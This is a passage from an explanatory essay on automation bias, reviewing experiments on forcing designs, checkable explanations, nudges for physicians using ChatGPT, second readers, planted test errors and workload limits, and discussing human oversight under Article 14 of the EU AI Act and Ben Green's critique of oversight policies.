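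With the forcing designs, workers followed 48 percent of the wrong suggestions instead of 64 percent, but they still did much worse on the meals with wrong suggestions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because losses on the good suggestions seem to have offset most of the gains on the bad ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

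On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the aid is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the aid is right. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the aid is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is rough, since a small error in either figure would move it a good deal. Still, forcing seems to suit poor aids, or decisions in which following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

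None of the three designs did clearly better than the others, so this experiment is no reason to prefer a compulsory first answer to a simple delay. A 30-second delay on each of 100 cases a day would add up to 50 minutes. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure took about a third longer when they had to answer before seeing the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs. The difference was clearest when workers had to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoyed effort improved from 2 to 11 percent on this task, while the others' rise from 3 to 6 percent could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient alone. Forcing may have made everyone look at the plate again, but helped only some of them work out a full answer.

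### Explanations that make the answer easier to check

Designers once hoped that people would reject a bad suggestion if they could see the reasoning behind it, but in most experiments this hasn't happened. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, in line with the checking rule, that people skip explanations because reading one often takes about as much work as solving the problem. An explanation should therefore help only when it makes the answer easier to check.

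They tested this with mazes. In the first experiment, 340 online workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the exit it suggested. The other half also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Checking the route for a crossed wall is much easier than solving a large maze, but only slightly easier than solving a small one.

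The route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, so workers weren't just rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. The result is a little weaker than the theory predicted, since Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

Further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use. One version gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), which workers had to trace on the maze. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to follow. In another experiment, with 114 people, over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more. But in the greenhouse gas task the chance of a bonus made no clear difference, possibly because extra effort is enough to solve a maze but not to learn accounting rules.

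The maze explanations were unusually good because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A chatbot's summary of an invented case can be as fluent as its summary of a real one. A link to the exact passage of a judgment is closer to the highlighted route, because the reader can compare the claim with evidence that the chatbot didn't write. Suppose such links cut the cost of the check in the earlier example from 15 dollars to 3. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile would then fall from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Unlike accountability, the links make checking worthwhile without putting more pressure on the worker.

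### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that tells people where to direct their attention. The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had training in AI, but such training had not prevented errors in the team's earlier trial.

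Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also received a behavioural nudge, the researchers' term for a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. These physicians first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give them a realistic starting point. Each recommendation then came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

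Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. (The trial's listing on DecenTrialz gave a target of 50 participants. A larger sample usually makes a result more reliable, unless researchers decide to keep recruiting after seeing early results.)

The reported score combines cases where ChatGPT's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so we don't know how the nudge affected each. If the nudge changed nothing when ChatGPT was right, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt good advice, and this lowered their scores by 5 points on those cases, it must have raised scores by about 20 points when ChatGPT was wrong. Both patterns fit the trial's result because half the recommendations were wrong. With a tool that was wrong 5 percent of the time,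 the first pattern would raise scores by less than 1 point overall, and the second would lower them by nearly 4.

The trial also doesn't show that physicians checked more. The light gave them a second opinion from three other models, so they could have done better simply by distrusting any recommendation with a red light. The light may also have changed how often physicians consulted ChatGPT at all. In the earlier trial, only about 70 percent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The benchmark figure probably had less effect than the light, since a good test score is a poor guide when half the recommendations are wrong.

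A wrong signal could do harm by leading people to skip checks they need to make. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations, and a warning light turns red for 8 of the errors and 9 of the 90 correct recommendations, and green for the rest. A physician who checks all 100 and catches 60 percent of the errors will find 6. If she checks only the 17 red cases, she will find about 5 errors with a sixth of the work, which may be worthwhile. But if the light turns red for only 4 of the errors, she will find between 2 and 3 and won't check the 6 that are marked green.

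The trial may make such lights look more reliable than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors and the three other models had no part in making them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, especially if they were trained on similar texts. The confidence statement in the meal experiment did no better than a plain explanation, which also suggests that signalling uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. A better test would use real errors and report how physicians respond when the light is wrong.

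### Changing the work instead of the worker

With all these remedies, the same person still handles the same number of cases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats users, technical design and organisations as causes of automation bias. An organisation can reduce the number of checks, allow time for them, or find out whether they work. Organisations have used some of these measures under real workloads, whereas the experiments described so far used simulators, written cases or online tasks.

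In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, sending only doubtful cases to people worked. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a similar approach in breast screening. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with a score of up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial's good results are much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, but the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much the division of work contributed. A radiologist also still read every low-risk examination. An organisation that leaves low-risk cases to the tool alone will never see the tool's confident mistakes unless it also reviews a random sample of those cases.

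A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different things. Suppose each catches 60 percent of a tool's errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. But if 30 percent of the errors are too subtle for either reader, and each catches six-sevenths of the rest, together they catch only 69 percent. In the example where a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and an error costs 1,000 dollars, the second check would then cost 15 dollars and save about 4, or 12 if the misses were unrelated.

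A second person may not reduce errors if they aren't independent. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The co-pilot sat at the same screen, saw the same directives and had a set of multiplication problems to do. A second reader who first sees the tool's answer and a colleague's approval is in a similar position. To make the second reader independent, the organisation has to hide both until that reader has reached a view, so it pays for the whole job twice.

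Airport security has long used inserted test errors. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then reports whether the screener found them. One purpose is to counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. More frequent targets can also cause more false alarms, which in an office would mean people rejecting more of a tool's good work. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that it is hard to tell how much the test images improve their detection.

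Planted errors are more clearly useful for estimating d, the share of errors that a check catches, which an employer otherwise has to guess. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 percent. If they catch 6 out of 10, it could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the tool's own. Somebody also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or a false citation from the test will reach a judge.

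Cervical screening offers a precedent for limiting workload. US rules allow a technician to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. If the technician examines only areas selected by a machine, each slide counts as half, so the limit becomes 200. That is reasonable if the machine halves the work without missing anything important, but a limit that rises whenever a tool speeds people up won't protect the time needed to check the tool. The rule applied to every laboratory in the country, so there is no comparison group to show how many errors it prevented.

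In a small 2015 experiment, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read abdominal scans without an AI tool, at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10 percent of scans at normal speed to about 27 percent at the faster speed. This suggests that slower work could reduce errors, but halving a reviewer's queue would not necessarily have the same effect, since people may not spend the extra time on checking.

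The same uncertainty applies to protected time, which is time an employer reserves for review and doesn't count against output. The evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments with deadlines and the software company whose reviewers fell behind. It would probably help reviewers who skip checks for lack of time, but not those who look at the right evidence and fail to take it in. It also delays work, so employers are likely to cut it first when a rival delivers faster.

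### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

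These duties were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The experiments give limited support to the wording on awareness. Skitka's crews made fewer commission errors after learning about automation bias, but no fewer omission errors. If a provider met the requirement with a paragraph in the manual, that would be closer to the instruction to verify, which had no clear effect. The duty to make output interpretable is more promising if providers take it to mean that users can check the output with little effort.

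Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which the evidence indicates people can't do. Having a human overseer then makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. If the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with both subject to public review before adoption.

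Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records, so having a human overseer doesn't excuse them for supplying a bad tool. Defenders can add that people catch many errors. Most of the Berlin operators rejected AFIRA's wrong diagnosis in the later experiments, and consultants with GPT-4 usually got the brand case right. Removing the overseer would let those errors through and leave applicants and patients with nobody to appeal to.

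The reply addresses the claim that human oversight is useless, but Green's argument doesn't require a claim that strong. He can accept that oversight works for some tools and still object to a law that lets an organisation assume it works for its own. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could read that as requiring evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch at their normal workload. But the article sets no minimum share, and a provider could also try to satisfy it with a warning, a training course and an override button.
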